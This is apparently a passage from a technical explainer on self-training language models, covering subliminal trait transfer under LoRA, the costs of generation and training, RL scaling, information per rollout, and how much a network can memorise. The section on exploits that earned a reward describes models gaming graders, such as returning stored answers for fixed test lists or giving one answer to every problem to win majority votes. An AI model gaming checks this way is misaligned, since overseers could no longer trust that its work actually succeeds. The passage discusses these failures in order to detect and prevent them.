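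Self-training meets the condition because the generator and student are versions of the same network. If they are identical and use the same prompt, Δ is zero and there is no trait to pass on. Δ becomes nonzero when the generator comes from a different round or writes under a special prompt that developers leave out of the training data. STaR, for example, trains the original model in each round on data from the latest model. If an unwanted trait appears in the fifth round, returning to the original parameters may not remove it, because the fifth model's data could reintroduce it.

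### How robust the effect is

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. LoRA leaves an original parameter matrix W₀ unchanged and trains a small addition,

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B A,

where B and A are narrow matrices, α is a scaling factor and the rank r sets how many independent directions the addition can use. The wolf preference was strongest at rank 32. At rank 2 the student mentioned wolves in only 1.0% of answers, and at rank 512 in 10.3%. When Nief and colleagues trained all the parameters instead, the tested animal preferences did not transfer.

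The effect also depends on the prompt. At rank 32, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with the prompt used in its training, but in 12.9% without a prompt. When Nief and colleagues switched on the added matrices only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt, most of the effect returned for cats and eagles, while switching them on everywhere else did not restore most of it. Google's Gemma 3 also showed the effect, but Llama 3.1 did not.

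These results suggest that accidental transfer is less likely in a run that trains all parameters. They may not apply to OpenAI's models, in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The open-model experiments also tested harmless preferences rather than the misaligned behaviour that matters most for safety.

One remedy is to leave out of training the tokens on which teacher and student make different predictions. Nief and colleagues cite work by Schrodi and colleagues in which this eliminated the effect. It requires comparing both models' predictions over all the data. In a self-training run, it may also remove what the student is supposed to learn. For example, when a model learns addition from its improved successor, the two may disagree precisely on the carried digit.

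Testing the trained model for unwanted traits avoids this loss, but developers have to know what to look for and use the right prompt. A safety test that left out the training prompt could have missed most of the preference for wolves.

### Exploits that earned a reward

A flawed grader can cause a model to learn behaviour that no one intended. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the grader tests it on three fixed lists. A program that recognises these lists and returns stored answers passes without sorting anything. Once that program is in the training set, the model learns from it just as it does from any other accepted solution.

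Selection makes such exploits more common, especially on hard problems. If 1% of attempts use an exploit that always works and 20% are honest solutions, about 5% of the accepted attempts are exploits. If only 0.5% are honest solutions, that share rises to two thirds. Training can also reinforce an exploit far more often than an honest solution, because the same exploit may work on many tasks while an honest solution usually fits only one. This happened during reinforcement learning to the model that gave every problem the same answer to win a majority vote.

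Even if developers repair the grader and start again from an earlier model, training on the accepted attempts they saved will still teach the model the exploit. The harm might also extend beyond the original task, since Nief and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave more broadly.

The simplest remedy is to rescore the saved attempts with tests that the model never faced during generation. Someone has to write these tests, and running them takes computing time. Reading a random sample of accepted attempts can reveal tricks that no test was written to catch. If a sample of 300 contains no exploits, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the accepted attempts are exploits, provided the readers would recognise one. At five minutes per attempt, reading the sample takes 25 hours, and developers have to repeat the check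 whenever the model has changed enough to find new tricks.

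## What does a self-training run cost in compute and engineering?

The checks described so far take people's time, but most of the expense of a self-training run is computing power. Engineers estimate the computation needed in FLOP (floating-point operations), counting each addition or multiplication of two numbers as one operation.

### Counting the operations

To process one token, a network multiplies each of its N parameters by some number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes about 2N FLOP. Training needs this forward pass and also a backward pass, which works out how each parameter affected the loss. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it computes derivatives both for the parameters and for the signals between layers. For D tokens, this gives

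training ≈ 6ND FLOP,

generation ≈ 2ND FLOP.

Both formulas are for dense networks, which use all their parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, N is the number used per token. The formulas also leave out the network's comparisons between tokens, which add noticeably to the compute needed for long texts.

Suppose that developers want to train a model with 8 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of its own text.

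| Step | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training on one trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² |
| Generating one trillion tokens and keeping all of them | 1.6 × 10²² |
| Generating four trillion tokens and keeping one sample in four | 6.4 × 10²² |

If the developers keep all the generated text, generating it takes a third as much compute as training on it. If they keep only a fraction *f* of the text, generation takes 1/(3*f*) times as much compute as training, so it exceeds training once the filter rejects more than two thirds. On hard problems where only 1% of samples pass, generation takes about 33 times as much compute as training.

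Checking can add a similar amount of compute. A grader of the same size uses about 2N FLOP for each token it reads, so self-grading four trillion tokens takes another 6.4 × 10²² FLOP, and more if the model reasons before grading. If developers take a majority vote over 32 attempts per problem and then train on only one of them, generation takes about 11 times as much compute as training.

### Why generation takes longer than its FLOP suggest

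During training, a graphics processor (GPU) can work on thousands of tokens at once because the whole text already exists. During generation, each token depends on the one before it, so the GPU has to fetch all the parameters from its memory again for every new token. This takes much longer than the arithmetic.

Nvidia's H100, a GPU widely used for language models, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and read about 3.3 terabytes per second from memory. A model with eight billion parameters of two bytes each takes up 16 gigabytes. To generate one token, the GPU reads all the parameters, which takes about 5 milliseconds, and does the arithmetic, which takes about 0.016 milliseconds. A GPU that generates one text at a time therefore uses about 0.3% of its arithmetic capacity.

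The GPU can work faster by writing many texts at once, because it then fetches each parameter once and uses it for all of them. In this example, reading and arithmetic would take about equally long with about 300 texts, but memory usually runs out first. For each text, the GPU stores a key-value cache of intermediate results from all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes 128 kilobytes per token, or about 1 gigabyte for a text of 8,192 tokens. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold about 60 such texts next to the parameters, but only about 15 if the texts are four times as long, as in long mathematical reasoning. The GPU also has to read these caches for every new token.

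Hugging Face, which hosts open models and data sets, found that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b left enough memory on a single H100 for only about 5 texts of 8,192 tokens. When the model was split across two GPUs, there was room for about 99 texts, and the number of tokens per second per GPU rose by a factor of 1.95.

Another technique, speculative decoding, makes generation more like training. A method that needs little compute guesses the next several tokens, and the model checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps them up to the first mistake. Hugging Face had models rewrite web pages as tutorials and took the guesses from phrases in the prompt and in the text written so far. The best variant made SmolLM2-1.7B, the company's small model, run 1.75 times as fast. A simpler variant slowed several larger models, including Qwen3-14B by 16% and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 by 11%. These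 models accepted only about a quarter to a half of the guesses, and checking the rejected ones took more time than the accepted ones saved. This kind of guessing will probably help less when a model reasons about a problem, because it copies less from its prompt than when it rewrites a page.

### What large projects have used

Nakamura and colleagues report that generating one billion tokens for self-training took less than a day with both OLMo-2 models on eight H200 GPUs (successors to the H100 with more memory). Training on those tokens with the same GPUs also took less than a day. At that rate, generating a trillion tokens would take up to 192,000 GPU-hours, and training on them would take up to another 192,000.

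The best figures at the trillion-token scale come from using other models to rewrite web text, which is not self-training but involves the same kind of work. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over one trillion tokens to compare prompts, generators and sources. According to Hugging Face, the project ran 90 experiments and used 12.7 GPU-years, or about 111,000 GPU-hours. Its main product is FinePhrase, a data set of 486 billion tokens. Niklaus and colleagues compare the H100 GPU-hours needed to generate it with those for earlier data sets.

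| Data set | Generator | Tokens | GPU-hours | Tokens per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | Mixtral 8x7B | 25 billion | over 10,000 | under 2.5 million |
| SYNTH | Fine-tuned models | 80 billion | 4,000 | 20 million |
| REWIRE | Llama 3.3 70B | 400 billion | about 352,000 | about 1.1 million |
| FinePhrase | SmolLM2-1.7B | 486 billion | about 14,700 | about 33.1 million |

Llama 3.3 70B has 41 times as many parameters as SmolLM2-1.7B and produced about 30 times fewer tokens per GPU-hour, so the time per token is roughly proportional to N, as the formula predicts. Scaling the two rates to 8 billion parameters gives 7 to 10 million tokens per GPU-hour. Generating the four trillion tokens in the example would then take 400,000 to 570,000 GPU-hours. Training on the trillion that pass the filter would take about 33,000 GPU-hours if the GPUs run at 40% of their peak speed, a reasonable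 rate for a well-run job. Generation thus needs only a third more FLOP than training but 12 to 17 times as much GPU time. On 1,000 GPUs, generation would take 17 to 24 days and training less than a day and a half.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. The models that rewrote web pages also had to read them, and FinePhrase's source pages were on average about three times as long as the new texts. A model that writes from a short prompt avoids that work, but long reasoning fills memory with caches and slows generation.

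Niklaus and colleagues also found that using a larger generator rarely helped. They trained a 6.2-billion-parameter model on mixtures of human and rewritten text. It scored 16.85 on average with a 1-billion-parameter generator and 16.69 with a 27-billion-parameter one. A complicated rewriting prompt was an exception, for which a 4-billion-parameter generator did better than a 1-billion-parameter one. In most cases, developers who want to rewrite text for a large model can use a small generator and save most of the compute. In strict self-training they can't, because the generator is the model being trained. Self-training is therefore a compute-intensive way to rephrase documents, and is easier to justify for tasks where the model has to learn from its own attempts.

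### From a benchmark speed to a finished data set

The figure of 14,700 GPU-hours for FinePhrase is calculated from the measured speed of 9,200 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, 100 GPUs would need about six days. The run took closer to two weeks because of restarts, failed workers and competition for the cluster. Reserving all 100 GPUs for two weeks would have taken 33,600 GPU-hours.

Hugging Face reports that, at first, a single malformed document could crash a worker (one of the 100 parallel jobs), which then lost all its progress on the task. The engineers made the program skip such documents, but it did not record them as done, so each restart had to reread the saved results from the beginning. This sometimes wasted several hours of GPU time per worker. The workers also interfered with each other when they saved files to the same place. These faults are not difficult to fix,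 but they appear only at scale, when the GPUs are already running.

Standard software now handles some of this work. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes an open framework from Nvidia that saves completed groups of records, repeats failed requests and lets an interrupted run continue from the last saved group. Users can also inspect a small sample before starting the full run, which lets them find a bad prompt using little compute.

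### Keeping machines busy in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs new rollouts throughout training, so generation and training have to share the machines. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) ran the largest public study of how to organise this, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200, a newer GPU than the H100, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers. One group of GPUs generated rollouts and another trained the model. In the basic setup, each update used 48 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem and up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per attempt.

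Rollouts differ greatly in length, and if the training GPUs wait for a complete batch, they sit idle until the longest rollout ends. Many of the generating GPUs' slots are empty during that time too. If the average rollout has 4,000 tokens, the longest has 12,000 and all grow at the same speed, a slot is empty two thirds of the time on average. Khatri and colleagues limited the problem by interrupting overlong reasoning with a phrase that makes the model give its final answer.

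Asynchronous generation fills the remaining gaps. In PipelineRL, the variant that worked best, the generating GPUs never stop. After each update, the training GPUs send them the new parameters, which they use to continue their half-finished rollouts. A rollout can therefore begin with one version of the model and end with a later one. To keep the versions from drifting too far apart, the training GPUs pause when they are eight updates ahead. Khatri and colleagues compared PipelineRL with generating a large batch and then making several updates from it. Final accuracy was similar, but PipelineRL reached it with much less compute.

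The price is stale data, since the model trains on text that an older version produced. The usual correction gives each token a weight of

ρ = p(token, current model) / p(token, model that generated it).

If the current model is twice as likely to choose the token, the token counts double. A very unlikely token can have an enormous weight, so the method that Khatri and colleagues preferred caps ρ.

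This correction introduces errors even when the data is not stale. Generation and training run on different software, which does the same calculation in a different order. Because computers round after each step, the two programs compute slightly different probabilities even with identical parameters, so ρ is not exactly 1. Random errors of 0.1% per token partly cancel, but over 10,000 tokens they still typically change the probability of the whole rollout by about 10%. The training algorithm corrects for this difference as if the model had changed.

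In an early version of their method, Khatri and colleagues computed the network's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs, which raised the estimated final accuracy from 52% to 61%. Removing this fix from the finished method made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but hurt Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta. The damage from the rounding mismatch therefore depends on the model and on the rest of the training method.

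Many rollouts also have no effect on the model, because when all 16 attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, none is better or worse than the average. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all 16 attempts right in 44% of cases, and one that solves it 1% of the time will get all 16 wrong in 85% of cases. Khatri and colleagues stopped using a problem once the model had solved it in at least 90% of attempts, which improved final accuracy.

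### Runs with access to tools

Some tasks require the model to run programs, search the web or operate other software during a rollout. Each rollout needs its own environment so that one attempt can't change the files another depends on. These environments take time to start, and the GPU may sit idle while a program runs.

They also have to limit what the model can do. Greco and colleagues recommend running generated code in isolation, with limits on time, network access and files, and with credentials that give access only to what the task requires. For training with tools, they also recommend restricting the model to a list of permitted tools and reviewing the recorded interactions before training on them. Safety concerns can also delay a run when the hardware is ready, as when OpenAI held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August 2026.

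### How much accuracy more compute buys

Khatri and colleagues describe the progress of a reinforcement learning run with a curve that levels off. If R₀ is the share of attempts that succeed at the start and R(C) the share after compute C, then

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In ScaleRL, the finished method, B was about 2, so the model makes 80% of the gain by twice C_mid, 94% by four times and 99% by ten times. Most of the compute in a long run therefore goes to the last few percentage points of the gain.

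The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 and found that it closely predicted the rest. They measured accuracy on 1,000 problems held out of the training set, and estimated from repeated smaller runs that A was uncertain by about 2 percentage points. The fit is useful for planning, because a developer can stop a poor method early. It is weaker evidence about the ceiling, because a success rate can't exceed 100%, so any suitable curve has to level off somewhere, and the test covered only one doubling of compute.

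Khatri and colleagues also raised the estimated ceiling by allowing longer reasoning and by using larger batches, though both changes slowed progress at first. Llama 4 Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's final performance with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. A plateau in one run may therefore come from the training method rather than a limit on what the model can learn.

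In early 2025, such runs were still small compared with pretraining. Khatri and colleagues cite a run of 100,000 GPU-hours for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or 3.75% of the compute used to pretrain it. They also cite about tenfold increases in the compute for such runs from one generation of OpenAI's and xAI's reasoning models to the next.

### At most one bit per rollout

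A pass-or-fail reward, like any verifier's verdict, carries at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

This is 1 when p is 50%, and 0.47 when p is 10% or 90%. The rest of the rollout may be thousands of tokens long, but by the data-processing inequality it adds no outside information unless a tool returns something new.

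The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares this with pretraining. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands takes about 16 bits. This falls to about 11 bits because some tokens are more common than others, and to about 3 bits when a well-trained model also uses the context, so pretraining offers about 3 bits per token. A reasoning rollout of 10,000 tokens offers at most 1 bit, or 0.0001 bits per token. For long tasks in which a model works with software, Ord assumes a million tokens per rollout, which gives at most a millionth of a bit per token.

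Reinforcement learning both generates each token and trains on it, which takes about 8N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters, while pretraining takes 6N. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens, pretraining provides about 40,000 times as much information per FLOP as reinforcement learning. The difference is even larger when measured by GPU time, because generation is slow.

The total amounts of information differ just as much. ScaleRL's longest run made 7,400 updates. Even with 2,048 problems per update and 16 attempts at each, the rewards contained at most 242 million bits, or 30 megabytes. A trillion tokens of human text at 3 bits each contain about 375 gigabytes. Fine-tuning on accepted answers has the same limitation. If each sample in the worked example is 1,000 tokens long and a quarter of them pass, the pass/fail results for four trillion tokens of samples contain about 400 megabytes.

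These are upper limits on the information training offers, and a model may absorb far less. Ord also points out that some bits are more valuable than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while many of the bits in web text record details such as the exact wording of a hasty comment. The small number of bits also affects how many parameters a model needs to learn from them (see "How far can self-training change what a fixed-size model does?").

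### Denser signals

Developers can get more than one bit from a rollout. A score from 0 to 10 carries up to 3.5 bits. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

Step-level rewards give a separate verdict on each step of the reasoning, so a rollout of 10,000 tokens with 50 steps can yield up to 50 bits. They also identify where an attempt went wrong, whereas a single verdict at the end raises or lowers the probability of good and bad steps alike. But pretraining still offers 600 times as many bits for the same number of tokens. The verdicts also have to be right, and a verifier that can judge single steps is much harder to build than one that compares final answers.

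On-policy distillation provides a training signal for every token. The student generates the rollout, a teacher model computes its own probabilities at each position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In principle, this provides at least as much information per token as pretraining. The teacher only needs a forward pass over the text, which takes about 2 FLOP per teacher parameter per token and processes all the tokens in parallel. Where a good teacher exists, this method makes the one-bit argument much weaker.

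In self-training, no stronger teacher is available. The model could act as its own teacher if the developers put the correct answer in its prompt, much as STaR does with its hints. The signal is then dense, but the answer is the only outside information in it. An answer that is a whole number between 0 and 999 provides at most 10 bits, however many tokens the rollout has. Training may still make better use of a dense signal, because the model has already worked out how the answer bears on each step.

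### Does little information mean slow progress?

Ord also argues from published results in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* Using benchmark data for OpenAI's reasoning models, he estimates that reinforcement learning needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much compute at the time of use. In *How well does RL scale*, a web version of the essay, he extends this to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute, which other estimates equate with 1,000 times as much compute at the time of use. Since reinforcement learning needs about twice as many factors of ten as compute at the time of use, a comparable step would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

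The one-bit argument can't explain this result by itself. Suppose accuracy rises with the logarithm of the information received. If reinforcement learning needs 40,000 times as much compute per bit, its curve shifts toward higher compute, but each tenfold increase in compute still brings the same gain. The gains shrink only if the information per FLOP falls during training. This would happen if rollouts got longer as training went on. If their length grows in proportion to the number of rollouts so far, total compute grows with the square of that number, and 100 times the compute yields only 10 times as many rewards. The information per rollout also falls once the model solves most of its problems, unless the developers replace them with harder ones.

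Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. The second point is about the cost of using a model, but it also matters for training, because generating rollouts requires running the model. If a smaller model can do next year what a large one does now, each rollout will cost less and the same budget will pay for more rewards.

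On Khatri and colleagues' curve with B at 2, a 16-fold increase in compute, from a quarter of C_mid to four times C_mid, takes the model from 6% of its total gain to 94%. That gain is measured on new problems from the same collection as the training problems, whereas Ord's factor of a million is for a general improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Both figures can be right if reinforcement learning quickly makes a model better at the tasks it is trained on but does little for its performance on others.

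Ord offers roughly this hypothesis. He thinks pretraining gave models thousands of abilities that no one had aimed for, and that reinforcement learning will produce fewer such surprises. ScaleRL's results do not test this, because they cover only mathematics and programming, and the programming scores come from a run that trained on both. A proper test would add equal amounts of compute to pretraining and to reinforcement learning, then compare the gains on unrelated tasks.

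## How much can a network of fixed size store and compute?

A network's number of parameters stays fixed during a self-training run, however much compute developers spend. The number of parameters limits how much information the network can store, and the number of layers limits how many sequential steps it can compute before it writes the next token.

### Memorisation and generalisation

A model that correctly answers "What is 2 to the power of 100?" may have stored the answer or may be able to work it out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two with the help of compression. A program can use a model's probabilities to compress a text x to about −log₂ p(x) bits, so a text that the model predicts well gets a short code. They compare the code length under the trained model with the code length under a reference model, which represents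 the general patterns in this kind of text:

memorised bits = log₂ p(x, trained model) − log₂ p(x, reference model),

or zero if the difference is negative. If a sentence takes 150 bits with the reference model and 40 with the trained one, the trained model has memorised 110 bits of it. Whatever the reference model can also predict counts as generalisation. A reference model that can do arithmetic gives the correct power of 2 a high probability, so a correct answer hardly counts as memorisation.

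The capacity of a network is the largest number of bits that it can memorise about any training set.

### Measuring capacity with random strings

Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can't learn to predict them better by generalising. Morris and colleagues made strings of 64 tokens, each drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore contains 11 bits of information, and each string 704. If a model can encode its training strings in fewer bits than this, it must have stored something about them.

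Researchers trained networks with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on sets of different sizes. The networks memorised small sets completely. With larger sets, the total they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a network with one million parameters can hold about 5,100 strings. The version of *How much can language models memorize?* presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 gives the same figure.

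Most of these networks used 16-bit numbers. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision to 32 bits, the average capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits don't store training data. Individual 16-bit networks stored between 2.86 and 3.94 bits per parameter. All these figures are lower bounds, because training may fail to find the parameters that would store the most.

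Other experiments give different constants. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that learned random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.0 bits for each parameter that LoRA adds to Qwen2.5-1.5B. The figure of 3.6 therefore applies to one kind of network and training, and other networks may store more or less.

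### Real text that exceeds the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with carefully deduplicated web text. As long as the training set fitted within the network's capacity, the network memorised individual passages and did not get better at predicting new text. Its predictions even got worse as the set approached that capacity. Once the set exceeded the capacity, the predictions improved quickly and the network memorised less about each passage.

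One explanation is that a full network can lower its loss further only by storing what many passages have in common. The recitation results fit this. Networks trained on very small sets could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens, while those trained on very large sets completed training passages hardly more often than passages they had never seen.

Large models are trained on far more information than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At about 3 bits per token, that text contains more than 1,500 times as much information as the model could store at 3.6 bits per parameter.

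The text used in a self-training run can easily contain less information than the model can store. When a model writes freely from a start marker, the only new information in the text is the random choices made in sampling, which are useless to memorise. Alemohammad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B 40 times on the same 5 million generated tokens, which would fill at most about 5% of its capacity. The model had ample room to memorise the random choices, which may be one reason some of its gains disappeared as training continued.

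### Facts per parameter

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) measured how much factual information a model stores. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a field of study, an employer and a place of work. Each person's data contain 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The training text expressed each attribute in one of 50 sentence patterns. The score counts only the tokens that carry facts, so predicting stock phrases such as "received mentorship and guidance" does not raise it.

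GPT-2 networks of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. The wording can differ each time, and a single pass through a corpus may present a well-known fact many times. Rewriting human documents can help a model store their contents, even though it adds no new facts, because each version presents the same facts again.

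Storage also depends on the precision of the parameters and how they are arranged. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained 16-bit parameters to 8 bits without losing any facts, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. They suspect that networks need to train at 4-bit precision to avoid this loss. They also tested mixture-of-experts networks with 32 experts per layer, which use only 8.8% of their parameters for each token. Capacity per parameter fell by a factor of only 1.3 after 1,000 exposures and 1.5 after 100. For storage, N is therefore close to the total number of parameters, whereas the compute formulas use the much smaller number active for each token.

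The two main estimates, 3.6 and 2 bits per parameter, differ mostly because they measure different things. The 3.6-bit estimate comes from training on random strings and includes every improvement in predicting each token. The 2-bit estimate comes from training on biographies and includes only facts, although the network also has to use parameters to represent sentence patterns and to recognise the same fact in different wording. The amount of training also differed. In Morris and colleagues' setup, a network with 6.9 million parameters would see each string about 57,000 times if the training set were just large enough to fill the network.

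### A claim of exponential capacity

A recent result seems to contradict both estimates. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer networks on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France" and looked for the smallest width (the number of values that represent each token) at which a network could learn all of them. The number of facts a network could learn grew exponentially with its width. A width of 19 was enough for 49,920 facts, and the layer itself had 4,617 parameters.

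But those 4,617 parameters can't contain all the facts. Each answer is one of 16,640 entities, and specifying it takes 14 bits, so the facts contain about 700,000 bits. Even at 32 bits each, the parameters can hold no more than 148,000 bits. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which has a row of 19 parameters for every entity and relation, or about 316,000 parameters in total. Counting all parameters, Basareh and colleagues calculate 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest data sets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

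The experiment gives a better reason to doubt the exact constants. Basareh and colleagues showed each fact up to 40,000 times and tuned the training settings extensively. When they tuned only the learning rate and the number of facts per update, the networks needed many more parameters. Published capacities may therefore partly reflect how well the researchers trained their networks. It is also unclear how capacity would grow if the embedding table had a fixed size, as it does in most language models.

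### What 8 billion parameters can hold

A byte has 8 bits, so every bit per parameter adds one gigabyte to the capacity of a model with 8 billion parameters.

| What the estimate counts | Bits per parameter | Capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| Facts after 1,000 exposures | 2 | 2 GB |
| Facts after 100 exposures | 1 | 1 GB |
| Facts after rounding to 4 bits | 0.7 | 0.7 GB |

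The model itself takes up 16 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Two gigabytes could hold the invented data for about 336 million people, not counting their names. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that even a 7-billion-parameter model could store all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They base this rough guess on about 20 billion words of text, which they think contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge.

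All the figures for 8 billion parameters are extrapolations. Morris and colleagues measured capacity in networks of up to 20 million parameters, 400 times smaller. Allen-Zhu and Li's largest set of biographies contained about one billion bits, enough to fill a network of about 500 million parameters.

For comparison, the pass-or-fail rewards in the longest ScaleRL run contained at most 30 megabytes of information, or 1.5% of two gigabytes. Storage probably doesn't limit such a run, and changing a model's behaviour may take very few parameters (see "How far can self-training change what a fixed-size model does?").

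### How low-quality text crowds out facts

A model may store far fewer facts than its capacity allows if its training data also contain a lot of worthless text. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with a mixture in which one eighth of the tokens came from useful biographies. The rest was junk, made up of biographies of 100 million other invented people, so many that the model could learn almost nothing about any of them. The model still saw each useful fact 100 times, so training took eight times as long as it would have without the junk.

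With junk in its training data, the model stored about 20 times fewer bits of useful facts than it did after 100 exposures without junk. More training recovered most of the loss, but slowly. After 300 exposures, the model still stored 3 times fewer bits than that baseline. The factor fell to 1.5 after 600 exposures and 1.3 after 1,000. Training for 1,000 exposures took 80 times as long as the original run without junk.

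The constant stream of new, unrelated facts in the junk probably disturbed the network's parameters before repetition could fix the useful facts in them. The junk can't simply have filled up the network, because the model stored almost none of it. In a variation of the experiment that supports this explanation, the junk described only 1,000 people over and over in different words. It did no harm, although it made up the same share of the tokens.

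Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the harm from junk data by putting a special token in front of every useful biography, much as a developer could put "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia article. With the token, the model's capacity for useful facts after 100 exposures fell by a factor of 2 instead of 20. After 300 exposures, the model stored as much as one trained without junk stored after 100. The model learned that facts after the token were worth storing, even though nothing in the data explained what the token meant.

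*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that models trained on a mixture of biographies and web text memorised almost none of the biographies if the models were below a critical size. The same happened to a model of a given size if biographies made up too little of the mixture. A small amount of good text can therefore have almost no effect on what a small model stores.

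When a model trains on its own weak output, the effect depends on how the output is weak. If the model invents a new birthplace or date every time it writes about an obscure person, its text is much like the harmful junk, and filters that remove only repetitive text would miss it. Output that keeps repeating the same few statements is more like the harmless kind, although the model may still lose variety in other ways.

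Developers can apply the remedy with little extra work, since they know which documents in a run were written by people and which samples passed a reliable check. They can put a marker in front of only these. But Allen-Zhu and Li trained new networks on random facts and didn't test model-written text. A self-training run starts from a trained model that already assigns high probability to what it makes up, so both the harm from made-up text and the benefit of markers could be smaller.

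### What the storage limits leave open

The measured capacities apply to information that a network has to store piece by piece, such as random strings and unrelated facts. Many skills take up much less space because a short rule replaces a long list. A table with the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 99,999 has 10 billion entries of almost 18 bits each. That is about 22 gigabytes, more than an 8-billion-parameter model can store. A model that adds column by column only needs the sum of every pair of digits, with and without a carry. These 200 entries take less than 1,000 bits, though the model also has to store the procedure for using them.

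A model can also store facts in less space when the facts follow a pattern. Basareh and colleagues found that narrower networks were enough when every relation worked in both directions, as with siblings. This advantage appeared only after extensive tuning, so a network doesn't always learn the more compact way to store the facts.

The difference between facts and skills also appears in large models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on facts that they could not work out, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models were hardly better than older ones of the same size, with an estimated improvement of 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The improvement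 would have been 1.29 points a month if recall of facts had improved as fast as performance on common benchmarks.

Part of the relationship with size comes from how Li chose the questions. He dropped those that a more capable reference model got wrong and a less capable one got right, which makes the advantage of larger models look more consistent. The lack of progress over time matters more for self-training, and this selection is a less obvious explanation for it. Better training methods seem to put more skill into the same number of parameters but hardly any more rare facts.

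A model can also use facts it hasn't stored. If a search program adds a document to the prompt, the model only needs the skill to read it. This retrieval often works for obscure facts that models fail to recall. In Kotha and colleagues' test with anatomy questions, looking up textbook passages helped far more than training on paraphrases of them. Developers can therefore keep rare or changing facts in a database and use self-training for skills, which also avoids some overwriting of old knowledge (see "What does a fixed-size model lose over repeated rounds, and can it be enlarged?").

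### The limit on steps in a single pass

A network may store everything it needs to solve a problem and still be unable to solve it in one pass. Nearly all language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer can combine information from many earlier tokens at once, but it needs the output of the layer below. The model therefore takes the same number of sequential steps to produce each new token, however hard the question is.

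Suppose a prompt gives n instructions for rearranging five numbered cups and asks for their final order. Following the instructions one at a time takes n steps. A transformer can add n small numbers largely in parallel, but nobody knows a comparable shortcut for tracking the cups.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove what transformers can compute with and without written intermediate steps. Their theorem applies to networks that keep the same number of layers as the input gets longer and round the result of every calculation to a fixed number of bits.

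| Written steps before the answer | What such a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None, or a number proportional to log n | Only problems in the class AC⁰ |
| A number proportional to n | Some problems outside AC⁰, including the cups |
| T | Any problem that a circuit with T logic gates can solve |

AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. Each gate can have any number of inputs, but the number of gates can grow no faster than some power of n. The network is limited to AC⁰ even if its width grows as a power of n. A width proportional to log n is enough for the positive results in the table.

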